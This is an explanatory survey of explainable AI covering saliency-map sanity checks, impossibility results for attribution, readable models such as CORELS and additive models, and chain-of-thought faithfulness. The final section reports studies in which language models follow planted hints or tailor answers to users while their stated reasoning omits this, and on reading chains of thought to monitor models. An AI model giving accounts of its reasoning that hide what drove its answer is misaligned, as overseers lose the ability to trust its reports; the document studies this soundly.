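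One test of the counterfactual search used a small network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. For a Black student with an exam score of 28, the network would have predicted an average grade if the score had been 33.5 and the student had been white. This revealed that the predictions depended on race. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race had no effect, because the search changes as few features as it can. White students' counterfactuals never mentioned race, though the same network made their predictions. An earlier version of the search, with a cruder distance measure, also returned a race of 0.3, where only 0 and 1 have a meaning, and a grade average of −1.6.

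A counterfactual shows the loan applicant with late payments a change that would have led to approval, which her Shapley values did not. If the lender refuses anyone above 25 per cent, and low debts would bring her to 20, she learns that low debts would have been enough. She still can't tell whether paying off her debt is wise, because the search treats features as independent and ignores the possibility that she would have to sell the car she drives to work. On images, the search is nearly useless as an explanation, because the smallest change that flips the label is typically invisible, like the one that changed the label from panda to gibbon.

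Explanation by example shows the user other cases. Software can retrieve the past cases that the model represents most similarly, or estimate which training examples most influenced an output by estimating how the output would change without them. A doctor can compare a scan with five earlier ones without technical knowledge of the model, but the model may represent two scans similarly for reasons unrelated to what the doctor sees in them. A counterfactual explanation could also use the nearest real person who received the opposite decision instead of an artificial case. This guarantees that the comparison is with a possible person, but Freiesleben and colleagues note that it raises privacy concerns. To give an overview of the whole model, Ribeiro and colleagues chose a small, varied set of cases and showed a LIME explanation for each.

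### Heat maps from scrambled networks

For years, researchers judged saliency maps largely by whether they looked sensible. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, showed why this is a poor test. They replaced the learned numbers, or weights, in trained image networks with random ones, one layer at a time from the output back to the input. After each step, they measured how similar the new maps were to the originals. In a separate test, they trained a new network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them. Such a network does no better than guessing on new images. A map that explains what a network has learned should look very different after either change.

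Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps stayed almost the same however much of the network was random. Those maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained model. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. In a picture of a junco, a small bird, the bird's shape remained visible after much of the network had become random, although the pattern of positive and negative attributions no longer matched the original. The shape remains partly because the formula multiplies by the input, which reproduces features of the picture in the map. A radiologist who trusts a heat map because it outlines the tumour might therefore approve one from a network that has learned nothing about tumours.

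*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) defends the failed methods with tests on pictures that contain two objects, only one of which determines the label. Guided Backpropagation now passed, as did plain gradients, because both highlighted the object that mattered. In an ordinary photograph with one main object, a map of that object may look much the same before and after the network's weights are randomised, so the original result depended partly on the pictures. The reply is fair, but it does not make visual judgement a valid test, since most users have only the ordinary photograph. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) supports a broader form of the original distinction, finding that methods that leave the gradients unmodified do respond when the weights become random.

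Researchers still use the weight test on new methods. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to an image classifier designed to show which patches it uses, and finds that the maps change a good deal, as they should. But passing is weak evidence, because a program that generated meaningless noise from the weights would pass too.

### Which explanation to believe

Different explanation methods often give conflicting explanations of the same output. Krishna and colleagues named this the disagreement problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). They interviewed data scientists about what counts as disagreement, such as different top features or the same features with opposite signs. They turned the answers into measures and found that common explanation methods often disagreed. In the interviews, 84 per cent of the data scientists said they met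 the problem in their daily work. Practitioners mostly used rules of thumb to resolve it because they had no agreed way to tell which explanation was right.

Some disagreement between methods is harmless because they define "contribution" differently, as in the example of the smaller of two numbers. It becomes a serious problem when a lender has to give an applicant one set of reasons, because the lender could pick whichever method produces the least embarrassing reasons.

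One response is to change the model. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models both to predict accurately and to make explanation methods agree, so that developers can decide how much disagreement to tolerate. Agreement could mean that the model has become simpler near each case, which would be progress, but the methods can also agree and all be wrong. Another response is to measure which method is most accurate and use that one. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), a benchmark that includes artificial data, found no method that was best in every setting.

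Even a single method can give different reasons for the same decision if the lender switches to an equally good model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compares models built from decision trees with linear models. Even when the two types made identical predictions, SHAP and LIME each attributed those predictions to different features depending on the type of model, across all the datasets and repeated training runs. The attributions may still be faithful to both models, because two models can agree about every real applicant and differ on the artificial ones that SHAP and LIME construct. But when an applicant is told that her debt counted most, that reason depends on the lender's choice of model as well as on her finances.

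*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, a ranking that orders every pair of them cannot be both faithful to each model and stable across equally accurate models. A computer has checked the core of the proof, which is four lines long. Suppose that income and tax paid carry almost the same information, and that two equally accurate models each rely on a different one. A faithful ranking must put income first for one model and tax first for the other, so it cannot stay the same for both. A developer can avoid this conflict by reporting income and tax as tied.

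### Explanations built to mislead

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, asked whether the owner of a discriminatory model could hide the discrimination from an auditor. LIME and SHAP both query the model on artificial variants, many of which look unlike any real person. The researchers therefore built a model with a detector that predicted whether an input was a real case or a variant. The model used race to decide real cases and a harmless feature to decide variants. One of their tests used COMPAS, a dataset about American defendants and whether they reoffended. They counted how often each feature appeared among the top three in the explanations, and found that harmless features displaced race in many of them, although race decided the real cases.

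This was a deliberate fraud, so it does not show that explanations of honest models are wrong. But it limits what a regulator can conclude from explanations that a company supplies, and regulators most need to catch the companies with something to hide. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence that combines LIME and SHAP. A more direct check would be to compare the model's decisions on real cases that differ in race and little else, because the detector could not identify real cases as a test.

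### No better than guessing

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that SHAP and integrated gradients cannot reliably show how a model's output would change if a feature were different. Applicants need this information to know what to change, and developers need it to check whether a model uses a watermark on an X-ray.

Imagine a user who looks at the attribution for income and concludes either that raising income would raise the model's output or that it would lower it. Let the sensitivity be the chance of a correct conclusion when the output in fact rises, and the specificity the chance when it falls, each for the least favourable model. A coin toss gives 0.5 for both, or 1 in total. The theorem states that

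specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity,

so the total for a user with the attributions is never more than 1 either. It covers every method whose attributions add up to the difference from a baseline and which, when a model simply adds separate effects, treats each effect on its own. The model must be flexible enough to bend, as neural networks are.

The proof relies on these methods taking account of how the model behaves far from the case being explained. For any behaviour near the applicant and any attribution, there is a model that has both, because its behaviour on very different applicants can be chosen to produce that attribution. The loan example shows this on a small scale, since the same Shapley values accompany two different answers about paying off debt. On this reading, the theorem reveals less an error in SHAP than a risk in how it is used. SHAP can correctly divide up the gap between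 one output and the average output and still mislead anyone who reads the result as advice.

To test whether a theorem about the worst-case model also holds for ordinary networks, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three of images. They raised and lowered individual features and compared the resulting changes in output with what the attributions suggested. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, perhaps because the networks had learned fairly simple patterns there, but on images every method was comparable to guessing.

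Their alternative is to state the question exactly and then query the model until the answer is clear. Testing whether ten pixels of a watermark affect an output would take about 20,000 queries. The test would detect a real effect over 90 per cent of the time and never raise a false alarm, provided that the output cannot change faster than a known rate. A developer with access to the model can easily run that many queries, but the method does not help a patient who receives only a heat map.

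Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, extended the negative results to more methods. They asked how much an explanation narrows down what the model could be. Before the explanation, an outsider knows one output, and many possible models fit it. An explanation counts as informative if the models that remain possible afterwards are less complex as a group, by a standard measure of how well a group of models can fit random labels. For models that can be any smooth function, neither gradients nor counterfactuals are informative. For decision trees of any depth, neither SHAP nor anchors are. (An anchor is a rule such as "income below £20,000 and two missed payments" that nearly guarantees the same output in similar cases.)

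For example, an applicant who learns from a counterfactual that an income of £45,000 would have been enough knows the model's output at one more point. If the output can change arbitrarily with income, the model might still refuse her at £46,000. If the lender guarantees that the output changes only slowly with income, the same counterfactual rules out many possible functions. Günther and colleagues proved that explanations become informative with guarantees of this sort or a limit on the depth of a decision tree, and that a gradient explanation is informative if it is certified to hold throughout a region. Their conclusion that one can deduce nothing tangible from current methods without such guarantees is a little strong, since the applicant's extra point is true and may be all she needs if her income reaches exactly £45,000. But their results mean that post hoc explanations are most informative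 for models that were already fairly simple.

### Whether the decision was wrong

Wachter and colleagues hoped that counterfactuals would give people both grounds to contest a decision and advice on how to get a better one. But a loan applicant who asks what to change accepts that the refusal was right, whereas one who contests it maintains that she would have repaid. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) proved in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that counterfactuals, LIME and anchors do not provide sufficient grounds for overturning a decision.

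Freiesleben and colleagues started from the usual account of how explanations help, in which a person notices that an explanation conflicts with common sense. For example, LIME might indicate that asking for a larger loan would have improved an applicant's chances, and she might reasonably object that a larger loan is harder to repay. If she is right and LIME fits the model closely enough, they reasoned, the model must be inaccurate for some input close to hers. But the error may not be at her own input, and most models are wrong somewhere. A counterfactual is similarly inconclusive. If an almost identical applicant would have been approved, and the two deserve the same decision, the model is wrong about one of them, but the mistake may have been approving the other applicant.

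They identified three kinds of evidence that would be enough by the lender's own standards:

- Equally good models disagree about the applicant. If a lender could just as well have used any of 100 models, and 30 of them would approve her, then at least 30 are wrong about her whichever decision is correct. A model picked at random from the set therefore has at least a 30 per cent chance of being wrong.
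- The lender had a fact wrong, and the model reverses its decision when someone corrects it.
- The model left out something decisive. A student whom software accuses of cheating can produce dated drafts of her essay.

None of this evidence is an explanation in the sense of LIME or SHAP, but an explanation can help someone find it. If a lender says it refused an applicant because her income is £30,000, and she earns £50,000, she knows to send a payslip. Wachter and colleagues had this use in mind when they described counterfactuals as a guide to checking one's data. But the payslip is what overturns the decision, and a list of the data the lender held would lead her to it nearly as well. Philosophers have not settled how much explanations help people contest decisions. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026), which examines this question for counterfactuals, notes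 that some now want to revise the right to explanation profoundly or reject it.

Freiesleben and colleagues would let applicants see their data and run the model on a limited set of alternative inputs of their own choosing. This resembles the repeated querying that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend, but on a scale one person could manage. An applicant could enter her correct income, or lower debts, and see the result directly instead of relying on an attribution. Wachter and colleagues list two of the reasons lenders have to resist: the model may be a trade secret, and people who can test it freely may learn to game it.

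## Models built to be readable

A lender whose model consists of four rules can print them on the refusal letter, and the applicant can work out whether lower debts would have helped. Cynthia Rudin (2018) argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that high-stakes decisions call for models like this, whose actual computation a person can follow.

Her central argument is that a post hoc explanation is a second model, built to imitate the first. If the imitation were perfect, the lender could discard the original and use the explanation instead, so the explanation must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the original 90 per cent of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and the applicant can't tell whether hers is that case. The argument applies better to LIME, which does build a second model, than to gradients. A gradient describes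 the original model correctly but very incompletely, and misleads mainly when people read too much into it.

Even an imitation that matches the original model's outputs may use different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that this model relied on race, and accused COMPAS of doing the same. But race is correlated with age and criminal record, so the simple model could have used race even if COMPAS never did. Based on COMPAS's documentation, Rudin thinks the tool would be readable if the company published it.

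### Rules and points

Rudin compares COMPAS with a list of rules that a program called CORELS learned from records in Broward County, Florida:

1. If the defendant is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
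4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On that data the list was about as accurate as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information about each defendant. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of those entries, roughly 73 per cent of forms will contain at least one mistake.

A probation officer could have made up such a list. CORELS found it by searching for the list that minimises

(share of training cases it gets wrong) + λ · (number of rules).

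With λ at 0.01, CORELS adds a rule only if it corrects at least 1 per cent of cases. There are far too many possible lists to try them all, so CORELS uses theorems to rule out most of them without testing them. It found the best list for Broward County in under a minute. Older programs for learning decision trees, in which the answer to each question determines the next question, add conditions one at a time and may use 200 when five would be enough.

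Scoring systems, which doctors have long used at the bedside, add up whole-number points. Rudin reprints one that predicts arrest within three years of release from prison. It gives a point for two or more prior arrests and a point for being 18 to 24, subtracts a point for being 40 or over, and has two more items about prior arrests. A 22-year-old with two prior arrests, neither for breaking a local ordinance, scores 2, which means a risk of 73.1 per cent. A 45-year-old with the same record scores 0, or 26.9 per cent. A judge can see at once that the score leaves out the seriousness of the current charge, and can take the charge into account. COMPAS also leaves it out, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

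### One curve per feature

Points are a crude way to treat a quantity such as body temperature, where both extremes are dangerous. A generalised additive model gives each feature its own curve:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ).

E[y] is the prediction, β₀ is a starting value, and each f is a curve learned from data. When the prediction is a risk p, g is the log odds, log(p / (1 − p)). Suppose the average pneumonia patient has a 10 per cent risk of dying, which is −2.2 in log odds. If a fever above 41.5°C adds 1 to the log odds, the total is −1.2, or a risk of 23 per cent.

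A doctor can read the effect of any temperature off the curve. They can't do this with a Shapley value, because it averages over different states of knowledge about the other features. Additive models miss effects that depend on a combination of features, so an extended version adds terms of the form fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) for a few pairs. The software fits the single curves first, then looks for the pairs that best account for the remaining errors. A person can inspect each pair's effect as a coloured grid.

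### The asthma rule

The pneumonia network that London defended came from an American project in the mid-1990s, which Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. The aim was to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard linear model. (AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived.)

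Researchers found the asthma problem in a less accurate model made of readable rules, not by examining a network. Trained on the same data, the rule-based model had learned that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an abstract for an AAAS talk, Caruana recalls that the team asked the doctors about this at the next project meeting. The doctors thought the pattern was probably real, a result of the intensive care that these patients usually received. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to admit might have sent patients with asthma home.

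The team assumed that the networks had learned the same thing. They could have fixed this, for example by removing asthma from the data, but they couldn't know what else needed fixing. Perhaps pregnant women also received extra care, and a network would recommend sending them home too. So the team chose logistic regression because they could read every weight.

By 2015, choosing a readable model meant giving up much less accuracy. Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model with pairs on records from the same project, covering 14,199 patients and 46 features. Its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.849 for boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The asthma pattern appeared again, and the model also showed similar patterns for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain that the 1990s team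 had not noticed. An expert can repair the model by deleting or redrawing a curve. Each curve averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one leaves the average predicted risk unchanged.

People can read a curve and still not know what to do about it. In the same model, the risk jumps at about age 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that doctors may treat patients over 85 differently, or that the jump may be an accident of the data. They would need more data to decide, whereas with asthma the doctors already knew which way the curve should go.

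Caruana has since come close to London's view of the network. His slides for a 2022 talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, describe the unrepaired additive model as correct for an insurer, who wants to predict which patients will die under usual care, but in need of repair before it guides treatment. Caruana and London still differ on whether a hospital should discover the need for repair through a trial or by reading the model. Testing on past records won't reveal it, because the asthma pattern is true of those records, and the repaired model may even score slightly worse on them.

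### Too much to read

The pneumonia model has 56 terms, few enough for a doctor to check one by one. Caruana and colleagues also built an additive model to predict which patients would be back in hospital within 30 days. It drew on 3,956 features and had 4,456 terms, too many for anyone to check, so the researchers showed the six that added most to an individual patient's risk. One patient, with a predicted risk of 93 per cent, had been an inpatient 19 times in the past year. Unlike a LIME explanation, these six terms are part of the model's calculation. But a mistake like the asthma rule could go unnoticed among the other 4,450 until it affected a patient whose doctor happened to look.

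Images are harder still, because a single pixel means nothing by itself and a curve for each one would be useless. A concept bottleneck model deals with this by making the prediction in two stages:

c = h(x), then y = f(c).

A neural network h turns the image x into scores c for named concepts, and a simpler model f predicts the output y only from those scores. For a knee X-ray, the concepts might include bone spurs and the width of the joint space, and the output might be the severity of arthritis. If h detects a spur that isn't there, a radiologist can correct the score and rerun f. The developers have to choose the concepts in advance, and usually need people to label thousands of images with them. The scores may also not mean what their names suggest. If they are decimals such as 0.63 rather than yes or no, h can learn to encode other information about the image in them.

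Prototype networks don't need named concepts. Rudin describes one she developed with Chaofan Chen, Oscar Li and others. Training picks out parts of the training photographs as typical of a class, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. The network then measures how similar the parts of a new photograph are to each prototype, and adds up the weighted similarities to score each species. The user sees the matched parts side by side. Unlike most heat maps, these comparisons produce the answer. But an ordinary neural network calculates the similarities, and it may match two heads for a reason the user doesn't see, such as the lighting.

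### Neural networks combined with rules

Neuro-symbolic systems also put a readable stage after an unreadable one, but their readable stage can carry out long chains of reasoning. In a self-driving car, a neural network could turn camera images into statements such as "pedestrian, 20 metres ahead, on the crossing", and a program could apply written traffic rules to them. An engineer can check the rules, and sometimes prove that the car will always brake when certain statements are true. If the network classifies the pedestrian as a shadow, the program will apply the rules correctly and still produce the wrong action.

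In Launchbury's terms this combines the first wave of AI with the second, and DARPA has funded it as a route to the third. Its programme Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR) tests whether deeply integrating the two produces systems that cope with unfamiliar situations and supply evidence that operators can trust them. ANSR's budget is small by the standards of AI Next. According to Forecast International's *Intelligent Partnership in War*, it rose from $9.6 million in fiscal year 2023 to $19 million in 2025, then fell to $4 million for 2026, which ended in September. Forecast International attributes the fall to a budget reorganisation and, probably, to the programme nearing completion.

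### What readability costs in accuracy

DARPA's notional chart of accuracy against explainability reflected what Gunning and Aha call an "inherent tension" between the two. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who invented LIME, shared this view. Their paper *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (2016) called using only interpretable models "often a severe limitation".

Rudin called the chart fictional and asked whether it would be fair to compare a decision-tree program from 1984 with a deep network from 2018. She also objected to the assumption that the dataset stays fixed. When she worked to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent on any fixed dataset. The big improvements came from understanding the results, finding errors in the data and trying again, which is easier with a readable model.

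Rudin also offered a reason to expect accurate, readable models in many fields. Very different models often fit the same data about equally well, and she calls the set of these models the Rashomon set. The larger and more varied this set is, the more likely it is to include a readable model, though there is no guarantee that it will.

For years, comparisons on tabular data mostly supported Rudin. In a 2018 credit-scoring competition, readable models did as well as opaque ones. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) found that the best additive models matched random forests and boosted trees on ten datasets from fields such as health care and finance. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) cites a similar result for seven additive models on 20 datasets.

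Opaque models have since improved. They now include tabular foundation models, which are pretrained neural networks that take a new table's training examples as input and make predictions without further training. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) is a continuing comparison of methods on 51 real-world tables. It uses Elo ratings, as in chess, and a method with a 400-point lead over another is expected to beat it on about ten datasets out of eleven. *TabAbax* (2026) gives the ratings of 99 methods as of November 2026. The readable additive model among them is the explainable boosting machine (EBM), a descendant of Caruana's model.

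| Method | Elo rating | Expected to beat the EBM on | Average amount by which the best method's error is lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 1,957 | 98% of datasets | 4% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1,411 | 71% | 17% |
| EBM (additive model) | 1,254 | – | 21% |
| Random forest | 1,173 | 39% | 23% |
| Linear model | 988 | 18% | 34% |

There is now a trade-off between readability and accuracy on tabular data, but it is smaller than the ratings suggest, because Elo counts how often a model wins, not by how much. If an EBM has an AUC of 0.90, a model with 21 per cent less error has 0.92. Whether that difference matters depends on the use. In a large screening programme, it could mean many missed cancers, which was London's concern. The comparison leaves out distribution shift, so it can't show which kind of model holds up better when conditions change.

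The predictive performance lost by using a readable model varies widely between datasets. In *XNNTab* (2025), boosted trees beat the better of logistic regression and a decision tree by 0.015 to 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), additive models lose most where the answer depends on many features in combination, but remain competitive on small tables. There is also no single readable method to try first. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 methods on 216 datasets. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, did best at predicting quantities, but no method was consistently best at sorting cases into classes. Methods that aim for very small models also took much longer to train.

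Given this variation, Rudin's more modest policy proposal makes sense. It would require anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how accurate the readable alternatives are, so that a hospital could see how much accuracy, if any, it would lose by choosing one of them. Her stronger proposal would ban an opaque model wherever a readable one performs equally well.

Making a model readable without losing accuracy is harder for images and text. Rudin reports that prototype networks have been about as accurate as the networks they were built from, but only their last stage is readable. A model that adds up points for words is fully readable but cannot distinguish "the drug worked and the placebo failed" from the reverse. Nobody can follow the billions of calculations in a large language model from start to finish.

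### Whether people catch more errors

People who can follow a model may still use it badly. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, with four experiments in which 3,800 people recruited online estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help. Some participants saw how the model worked, including the $350,000 it added for each bathroom, while others saw only its predictions. The model used either two features or eight, but its predictions were almost always the same, so any difference between groups had to come from how the model was presented.

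People who saw how the two-feature model worked were the best at guessing what it would predict. But on ordinary apartments they followed its predictions no more closely than people shown an opaque eight-feature model followed theirs. They would have done better to follow it, since the model alone was more accurate than the people who adjusted its predictions.

The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high. Participants who could see the model's workings corrected this error less than those who could not. The result held in a second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels. It disappeared in the third, where people wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model. The effect returned in the fourth, except among people who were warned that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh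 and colleagues concluded that the extra numbers had probably distracted people from the apartment. They suggested that software could flag unusual cases automatically and users could make their own estimates first.

The participants were members of the public pricing apartments with one kind of model, and a radiologist might behave differently. The participants also had to notice a strange apartment in the middle of a series, whereas the doctors on the pneumonia team had a meeting in which to think about a single strange rule. The researchers themselves used their model much as the doctors had used theirs. They could see how much it added to the price for each bathroom, so they could tell which apartments it would get wrong.

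## Explanations that language models give of themselves

People can't read a large language model the way the pneumonia team read its list of rules, but they can ask it for its reasons. If a model suggests that a patient has pneumonia and the doctor asks why, it will reply in fluent English. Many models also write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers train reasoning models to write long chains of thought because doing so often improves the answer.

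A language model can explain an answer after giving it or write out a chain of thought first, but either text may not describe the computation that produced the answer. The later explanation is generated text too, and ordinary training does not check it against the model's calculations. There is more reason to expect a chain of thought to be faithful, because the model writes it before the answer and uses the written steps as input for the words that follow. But the model's calculations may favour an answer before it writes any steps, or reach one by a route that the steps leave out.

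Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how coherent and understandable an explanation seems to people. A plausible explanation can persuade people even if it is unfaithful. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, imagine a self-driving car whose vision system detects a cyclist but classifies it as a static sign. If the chain of thought then describes the road as clear, engineers will look for the fault in the wrong place. Barez and colleagues suggest testing a step by replacing it with its opposite. If the answer stays the same, the step was not a reason for it. They estimate that about a quarter of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought treated them as a way to interpret the model. Among the medical papers, 16 of 42 did.

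### Planting a hint

Researchers usually test faithfulness by adding a known influence and checking whether it appears in the model's stated reasons. For one test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues reordered the multiple-choice options in a prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. According to Barez and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose the option in that position when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent on a set of tasks. The models' explanations never mentioned the order.

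In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested two models that write long chains of thought. According to Richard Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it, so a long explanation is not necessarily complete.

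Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, using 498 exam questions:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switched to that answer.
4. Count how many of their chains of thought acknowledge the hint.

The faithfulness rate is then

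(switches with an acknowledged hint) / (all switches to the hinted answer).

Another language model judged whether each chain of thought acknowledged the hint, and found an acknowledgement in 69.7 per cent of 10,276 cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It depended on the hint but was only weakly related to model size.

| What the hint told the model | Share of switches with the hint acknowledged |
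|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| A data tag labelled "answer key" contains this answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grading system expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without authorisation | 79.4% |

The two hints that models acknowledged least often are also the two most likely to come up in a hospital, where a model may read a specialist's opinion or its own earlier assessment. A doctor who wants a second opinion needs to know whether the model has just repeated an earlier opinion.

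The absolute rates of acknowledgement depend heavily on how the researcher runs the test. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8 per cent, almost twice Anthropic's. He suggests that his hints were more explicit, his judge was more lenient, and the model may have changed in the meantime. Judging the same chains of thought in a different way raised the overall rate from 69.7 to 82.6 per cent. Some of the switches in answer may also have happened by chance, in which case there was no influence for the chain of thought to acknowledge. Comparisons between models or hints within one study are therefore more informative than any single percentage.

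A user who sees only the final answer learns much less about what influenced it than one who also sees the chain of thought. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) analyses 10,506 cases in which a hint changed the answer of one of 12 open-weight models. In 55.4 per cent of these cases, the model acknowledged the hint in its chain of thought but not in the answer it gave the user. In 11.8 per cent, it acknowledged the hint in neither.

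Hints inside the question may also be unusually easy to acknowledge, whereas a hospital's assistant would get much of its information through tools that retrieve records and letters. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, along with signs of the user's views. The signs came either in the user's message or through a tool, and either as a summary or as raw material such as emails. When an answer took the user's side, the researchers checked whether the chain of thought recorded a decision to tailor it.

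All 15 models recorded the decision less often when signs of the user's views came through a tool than when they came in the user's message, and less often when the models had to infer those views from raw material. The difference between the message and the tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. An instruction to attribute information to its source narrowed this difference for only seven models. Some answers may have taken the user's side even without these signs, although Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by excluding cases where the model took a firm position without them.

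### When the model needs the written steps

A model can use the hint about the Stanford professor without working anything out, so it doesn't need to write about the hint. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, therefore argued in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) that hint tests are a poor guide to reasoning that is too hard to do without writing. METR treats the chain of thought as a scratchpad for difficult work rather than a report on the model's thinking.

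Researchers chose mathematics questions that the models had failed ten times out of ten, and added clues of varying difficulty. In one clue, two colleagues discuss a brainteaser by email, and the answer to the mathematics question is the solution to the brainteaser plus four. For each clue, the researchers measured the probability the model gave to the right solution when it could not write any steps. If this was 1 per cent or less, they counted the clue as requiring a chain of thought. In 21,272 runs with such clues, they found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue.

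That standard is fairly generous because the model only had to show the steps. If the clue is "7 + 8 * 2", a model could claim that it saw the multiplication in a dream, and its chain of thought would still pass if it correctly worked out 23. When METR counted only explicit mentions of the clue, the models were not reliably faithful even with difficult clues. An overseer might therefore see the arithmetic but get a false account of where the numbers came from. In medicine the source can matter as much as the steps, since a diagnosis that the model took from a referral letter is not independent evidence that the letter is right.

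METR also had another model read each chain of thought, without seeing the clue, and decide whether the first model had used one. It detected 99.3 per cent of the uses, and wrongly suspected a clue in 3.8 per cent of the solutions that had not used one. So a chain of thought can inform a careful reader even when it omits or misdescribes something. However, the experiment was artificial, because models often ignored the clues and the researchers wrote what they call a rather unnatural prompt to make them use the clues reliably.

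Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested more directly whether a model's answer depends on the steps it writes. They took chains of thought that had led to correct answers, changed one step (for example, by replacing a 2 with a 7), deleted everything after it, and had the model continue from there. If the model relies on what it has written, the error should carry through to the answer.

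With the model Gemma-2-9B, the error carried through in 3.9 per cent of cases on school mathematics problems, 22.3 per cent on exam questions from many subjects, and 40.9 per cent on a collection of hard reasoning tasks. The model's accuracy without interference fell across these tests, from 86.5 to 74.8 to 57.9 per cent. The type of error differed between the tests, but Jia and Mu found the same pattern when they changed only numbers, with 64.5 per cent of the errors carrying through on a harder set of arithmetic problems.

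On the school problems, the model usually continued to the right answer as if the error were not there. Anyone who checked the steps would have found a mistake that did not affect the result, but would not have seen the calculation that produced the answer. Barez and colleagues describe a case that arose naturally, in which a model wrote that a triangle's longest side was 16 and later used the correct value, 13, without comment.

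Jia and Mu's three models are small, and one that had learned from a reasoning model carried fewer errors through. An answer can also depend on both the written steps and factors they omit. Still, Jia and Mu's experiment and METR's both suggest that written reasoning is most informative when the task is hard for the model. Many high-stakes decisions, such as whether to approve an ordinary loan, are routine, and a capable model may not need written steps to make them. As models improve, they will probably be able to do more tasks without written steps, and their stated reasons for those tasks may become less informative.

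### Features and attribution graphs

To check a model's account of itself, researchers need some other evidence about the computation. Each layer of a language model passes on a long list of numbers, called activations. One number rarely has one meaning, apparently because the model represents more concepts than it has numbers and so spreads each concept over many of them. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that learns to rewrite the list as a combination of a few features from a very large stock:

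f = ReLU(Wx + b), x̂ = Vf + c.

Here x is the list of activations, f gives the strength of each feature, ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. Training adjusts W, V, b and c to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ fᵢ.

The first term penalises lost information. The second penalises using many features at once, which makes each feature more likely to correspond to something a person can recognise. Researchers then label a feature by reading the passages in which it is strongest.

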